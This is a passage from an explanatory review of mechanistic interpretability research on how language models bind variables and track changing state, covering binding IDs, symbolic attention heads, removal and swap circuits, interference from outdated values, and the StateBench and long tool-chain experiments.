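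Pictures also take up many more tokens than short lists, and the extra tokens alone could help. To test this, Buzeta and colleagues trained the text-only model with filler tokens that it could not attend to. It reached 57.5%, a gain nearly two-thirds as large as the gain from pictures, but still relied mainly on places. Pictures and filler together gave 83.6%.

Pretrained models changed in the same direction but by less. Buzeta and colleagues compared the strength of content-based and positional binding in three generations of Qwen models:

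| Model | Text version | Vision version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

A ratio above 1 means that content has more influence than place, and the text versions already had ratios above 1. The comparison is also weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because the released versions may differ in ways other than their training on images.

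Training on images doesn't remove order codes. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked five vision-language models about objects to the left or right of others in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*. The models answered using an order code that came mainly from the vision encoder, which turns the picture into vectors. Strengthening this code corrected up to 55% of wrong answers on natural photographs. These questions depend on position, which was irrelevant in Buzeta and colleagues' task, so both results are consistent with a model learning whichever code is useful for its task.

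### Variables without names

In the box prompt, the word "cup" appears in both the text and the question, so the model can search for it. Some tasks have variables that no word names, such as A and B in Li and Webb's ABA and ABB sequences. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B similar sequences with two complete examples each, such as "dog sun dog, ink hat ink, oak pin", where the next word should be "oak". The model got 95% right, and Yang and colleagues traced the answers to three kinds of attention head:

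1. Symbol abstraction heads work at the last word of each complete example. They find the earlier word that matches it and pass on the role that this word played, A or B, rather than the word itself.
2. Symbolic induction heads work at the end of the prompt. They look back at the last words of the complete examples and predict that an A comes next.
3. Retrieval heads find the word that plays role A in the unfinished example and copy it, which gives "oak".

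The evidence for the first two kinds comes from pairs of prompts such as "dog sun dog" and "sun dog dog", where the last word is the same but plays a different role. Patching these heads' outputs from one prompt into the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other rule. When Yang and colleagues disabled the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. With unimportant heads from the same layers, they had to disable almost all the heads in the model to get the same effect. The patching and disabling tests each used only 20 prompts.

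The symbolic induction heads are mostly different from ordinary induction heads. The two types' scores correlate at only 0.13, so predicting the next role doesn't seem to be a by-product of copying words. The retrieval step is a form of indirection. The model first computes a variable and then uses it to fetch a value, as a program does when it follows a pointer.

But this indirection involves only two variables, and each has a fixed place. A is always the first word of an example and B always the second, so "fetch the value of A" and "copy the first word" give the same answer. Yang and colleagues propose that the symbol abstraction heads pass on a word's relative position within its example. The heads' outputs also keep some information about the particular words, so the variables aren't fully abstract. A stronger test would use rules in which the same variable can appear in different places.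 The transformers that Li and Webb trained from scratch developed only the first of the three kinds of head, and applied the rule by gradually rotating the vector at the final position.

### How close this comes to addressable memory

Binding IDs are separate from the values they label, which is the most important property of an address. Researchers can swap the IDs without changing the words, and the model's answers change to match the swapped IDs. But the IDs lie on a continuous scale, and neighbouring IDs can be hard to tell apart. The lexical mechanism doesn't use an address, since it searches for the word itself. Together, these mechanisms resemble a table that the model can search by approximate row number or by name.

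Because the row numbers are blurred, wrong answers should come from nearby entries. They should be most common in the middle of a list and become more common as the list grows, even if the text stays the same length. They should also increase when the words can't identify the right entry. Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw this in patched runs where the word that the lexical or reflexive clue referred to was missing from the text. The model relied on the positional clue instead, and its answers scattered around the position that clue indicated.

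An order code would also make some phrasings harder than others. "The pen, the cup and the key are in boxes K, R and D, respectively" should be easy, because the objects and the boxes come in the same order. If the text lists the boxes in reverse order and points this out, an order code would put the pen in the key's box and the key in the pen's. The cup would still be in the right box, because the middle item of a three-item list keeps its position when the list is reversed.

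## What happens when a variable changes its value many times?

The objects in the box prompts never moved, but in the five-line Python program, `a` changes from 7 to 2, and a transformer keeps both assignments in its context. Unless its attention rule replaces old entries, as LEMA's does, the model has to work out which value is current. It could keep an up-to-date list of every variable's value as it reads, or it could wait until it sees the question and then work out the changes.

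### Working out the changes at the question

The pretrained models whose internals researchers have examined seem to work out a variable's current value only when they reach the question. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* Their texts list the contents of seven boxes, describe objects being added, removed or moved, and end with a phrase like "Box 1 contains the". CodeLlama 13B (2023), Gemma 2 2B (2024) and Llama 3.1 70B (2024) had to answer in a single forward pass.

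Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the vector at the last token. Global probes predicted which box, if any, held a given object. For objects mentioned in the text, their accuracy in CodeLlama was below 30%, against about 12% for guessing. Local probes predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the question, and their accuracy was nearly 90%, against 50% for guessing. So at the end of the prompt, the vector holds the contents of one box but no readable list of all seven.

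Tang and colleagues probed the sentences that changed the boxes and couldn't read the updated contents there either, which is evidence against a running list that stores each box's contents at a different position. They also found no sign that the model works through the changes layer by layer at the last token. If it did, a box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, and they weren't. These negative results suggest that the model collects everything relevant to one box in parallel. They are weaker evidence than the positive results because a linear probe can miss information in an unexpected format.

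### A removal that ignores the box

The model processes putting a new object into a box much as it processes the original description. It uses partly different attention heads for the two, but sends the order code through the same directions in the residual stream.

Removal works differently. Tang and colleagues measured how strongly the model favoured each object as the next word, with and without a removal sentence in the text. The sentence raised most objects' scores but raised the removed object's score much less, so the removed object fell in the ranking. It also fell, but by less, when the sentence was about a different box from the one in the question.

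The cause seems to be a tag that the model attaches to the object's name in the removal sentence. Probes could detect such a tag at both the object's name and the box number. Erasing it at the name made the model list the object again, but erasing it at the box number changed nothing. So the model relies on a tag that marks the object as gone without recording which box it left. This may be because the signal at the box number fades as the text adds more operations, while the one at the name stays fairly steady.

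In the original benchmark, this shortcut always gives the right answer because no two boxes hold the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues worked out three situations where it should fail and wrote 300 prompts for each. The table gives the share of prompts where the answer wrongly omitted the object, and the share of those failures that disappeared when the researchers erased the tag.

| Situation | Missing, CodeLlama 13B | Missing, Llama 3.1 70B | Repaired, CodeLlama 13B | Repaired, Llama 3.1 70B |
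|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes a hat from Box 0 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The second situation is the cleanest test. In the first, the text contains a mistake, so a human reader might also suspect that the writer meant Box 3. In the third, the model has to apply two operations in the right order, and erasing a tag can't give it that order. The larger model almost never failed there, so its 50% repair rate is based on about three prompts. The repair figures are for the best layer in each case, so they are a proof of concept.

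### A swap that changes only the address

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied how four Gemma and Llama models from 2024 and 2025 handle swaps. In their example, box R holds a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the model has to predict what R contains.

The models leave the rabbit and the sock with their original binding IDs. At the question, they replace R's ID with S's and fetch the object with that ID. Patching showed that information about the sock travels from its first mention to the answer without passing through the swap sentence. Patching the end of the swap sentence had only a limited effect, on the box in question, whereas it should have changed the answers for all the boxes if the models had written a complete new list there. Patching the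 colon just before the answer had a stronger effect for every box.

In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of the answers right. The whole model got 100%, and random sets of 38 heads got 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects. One group of these heads carries an address, meaning a position in the text. When Oh and Demberg copied the group's attention pattern from a prompt that listed the boxes in a different order, the model shifted towards the object at the copied position in its own text, and hardly at all towards the object from the other prompt.

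This circuit is consistent with the removal tag, since in both cases the models leave the original bindings alone and apply the change when they retrieve an answer. The removal depends on the object alone and the swap on the boxes alone, probably because a removal sentence names the object and the swap sentence names only boxes.

Working backwards from the question gets harder with several swaps. If the text swaps R and S and then S and T, a model asked for the contents of T has to go from T to S and from S to R before it can fetch the rabbit. Each swap adds a hop, which requires more layers. Oh and Demberg tried only one relevant swap, plus a distracting one in some prompts. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained and fine-tuned models on long sequences of swaps. One of the mechanisms their models learned resembles an associative scan, which combines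 neighbouring swaps first, then pairs of pairs, and so needs only three rounds for eight swaps. Ordinary pretraining apparently does less to encourage this mechanism. Tang and colleagues suspect that texts that name the objects discourage it.

### Old values that keep coming back

After hundreds of updates to a variable, models start to answer with outdated values. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of entries such as "landform: valley" for 46 categories in random order, with between 3 and 400 values per category, then asked for the latest value in every category. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. At 400 updates, the largest models still did fairly well, while nearly all the mid-sized ones had zero accuracy.

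Most wrong answers were old values of the right category. When there were few updates, they came from just before the latest value, and when there were many, from much earlier. With very many updates, the models also gave values that had never appeared.

Telling a model to forget the earlier values changed accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and the errors then clustered just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange into the prompt did help. In it, a user asks for the current values, an assistant gives them, and the user announces a new list. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it had at 30 to 45 without it.

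Wang and Sun conclude that language models have a limited capacity to resist competing values, much like human working memory, but one of their control tests complicates this. They kept the number of entries the same and varied only how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two categories and less than 5% right with all 46, although every category had at least 124 outdated values in both cases. So having many outdated values isn't enough to make the lookup fail, and the model also has to be doing many lookups for one answer.

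Those tests ended in May 2025. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models and asked either for the first value of each category or for the latest. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 300, average accuracy fell from 94% to 25% on first values and from 94% to 3% on latest values. The table gives three models' scores over the whole range, as a share of the maximum:

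| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | 99% | 12% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 99% | about 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 95% | 91% |

Chattaraj and Raj attribute the weakness on latest values to attention. *Learning to Forget* (2026) similarly points out that every stored entry takes part in every attention step and that nothing suppresses selected entries. But Claude Opus 4.5's score is hard to reconcile with a limit shared by all attention-based models. Attention can also give an old value almost no weight, as the hand-set lookup does with its bonus for later lines. So the weakness looks more like something training often fails to fix.

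The pattern of errors fits this. With 200 or more values per category, accuracy on the latest values in each session tended to be either above 85% or below 5%. If each of the 46 lookups were slightly blurred, most sessions should fall in between. The model seems instead to settle on one way of reading the list, which is right or wrong for all the categories together. *Compress and Forget* (2026) found that old values interfere more when the model's weights are stored with fewer bits.

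Reasoning before answering mostly didn't help in these tests. In three of the four pairs of models that Wang and Sun compared, the reasoning version did no better than the ordinary one. In Chattaraj and Raj's ranking of 39 models, o1 came first at recalling first values but 35th at recalling latest values. Each answer is a single lookup, so there is little to work out. A model could copy out the updates and keep a list of current values, but 46 categories with 100 updates each make 4,600 entries, and Wang and Sun's reasoning models reached their output limits at around 100 updates or earlier.

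### Reassignments, increments and swaps

In all these lists, each new value replaces the old one outright. Programs also contain lines like `x = x + 5`, where the new value depends on the old one. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such updates into four levels. Its benchmark, StateBench, creates all four versions of a problem from the same sequence, so they have the same number of variables, with updates in the same positions. The last column shows the median share of steps at which changing a value could change the final answer.

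| Level | Example | What the final value depends on | Steps that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | `x = 4`, repeated | any mention of x | 8% |
| Reassignment | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | the latest assignment to x | 8% |
| Increment | `x = x + 5` | the latest plain assignment and every increment since | 76% |
| Copy or swap | `x = y` | the histories of several variables, in order | 75% |

Swaps are harder than increments for a transformer in principle, although the two look equally demanding in the last column. The order of increments doesn't matter, so attention heads can count how often each amount occurred, and later layers can turn the counts into a remainder, which is needed because StateBench's increments wrap around at a maximum value. The paper proves that suitable weights exist for inputs of every length, if attention goes entirely to the best-scoring positions and precision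 grows with the logarithm of the length. The order of swaps does matter, and with five or more variables, no transformer of this kind with a fixed number of layers can handle every length, assuming a standard but unproven conjecture about circuits.

Trained models fall short of this. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, learned constants and reassignments well. With rotary position encodings, they stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. Without position encodings, they got worse as soon as sequences exceeded the training length. They never fully learned swaps, even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent model with a fixed-size memory, was accurate on the first three levels up to 64,000 assignments. Its memory can replace a stored value directly, so the architecture clearly matters here.

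Pretrained models without extra training did worse. Olmo 3 7B and a hybrid version with recurrent layers scored about 90% on reassignments but were at chance on swaps at every length. These figures are for the best of six surface formats, which include integer code, spreadsheet instructions, people moving between rooms and facts hidden in unrelated text. Some small models were almost perfect on constants in the hidden-facts format but close to chance when the same sequence appeared as spreadsheet instructions, so testing in only one format can give a very misleading picture of a model's ability.

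The newest frontier results, from September 2026, are for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These models did well on constants and reassignments, but on increments and swaps their accuracy fell to chance once the problems reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A typical assignment in StateBench takes about 25 tokens, so 10,000 tokens hold around 400 assignments.

Plain rebinding is thus much less of a problem for these models than it was for the models of early 2025. With at most 16 variables, those 400 assignments give each variable at least 25 values on average, though Wang and Sun's test with 46 categories may still be harder. The cause of the collapse on increments and swaps is less certain, because these models can reason before they answer and StateBench doesn't separate errors made in a single forward pass from errors in the written reasoning.

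### Writing the state out

Writing out the steps should help with swaps, because a model that records the state after every change only has to look back to its last record. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) tests how well this works in a 2025 model trained to simulate Python. For each step of a program, the model writes the next command and then the resulting values of the variables. The programs repeatedly shuffled the values of five variables, the hardest level in StateBench, for 8 to 128 steps.

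When the model wrote everything itself, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. GPT-5 was also less accurate on longer programs. Rahmani then inserted the correct command at every step, so the model only had to update the values. It got 90% of the 128-step programs right, or fewer than one error per thousand steps. Rahmani concludes that transformers can carry a state for hundreds of steps in this way, although the experiment stopped at 128.

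So the model could apply each command but often wrote the wrong one, which made every later state wrong. This is a copying error, since the right command is always in the program. There are only 120 ways to shuffle five variables, so a 64-line program almost certainly repeats at least one line. A model that finds its place by looking for the line it has just executed could easily continue from the wrong copy. Rahmani didn't test this explanation. If it is right, numbering the lines should help, because the numbers would act as a program counter.

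Full records have two other problems. They are long, and on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 4.1% of runs hit the 8,000-token limit. Text values also cause errors, because the same characters can become different tokens depending on their neighbours. On chains of five operations, the model got only 25% right when the values were text. It got all of them right for numbers, lists and other non-text values, though with only ten examples per type.

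Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested a longer chain. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit code, over 64 rounds and 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to pass them the right four numbers each time. After every round, one number gets a new value and the other three change names, so the task is almost entirely rebinding.

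Of the 34 runs that produced a code, 21 (62%) were exactly right. Another 71 runs produced no code, because the model looped or stopped early or because Pai and Xian aborted the run during development. The most common new error was in the step that renames the numbers. Seven long runs skipped rounds 40 to 47, and all seven failed. As in Rahmani's experiment, the model sometimes lost its place in the procedure, but here it also mixed up the values.

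Without the model's earlier reasoning in the context, runs with the same prompt and input collapsed. Moving that text from the model's reasoning channel into its ordinary messages didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. The numbers were still in the context, so the model seems to depend on its notes being in the reasoning channel, where it was trained to write them.

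A 62% success rate on chains of 196 calls implies about 99.8% accuracy per call. At that rate, a chain of 1,000 steps would succeed only about 9% of the time, and one of 4,000 steps almost never. The frontier models' collapse on StateBench's increments and swaps could therefore come from rare errors that accumulate over hundreds or thousands of written steps, even if each step is an easy lookup.
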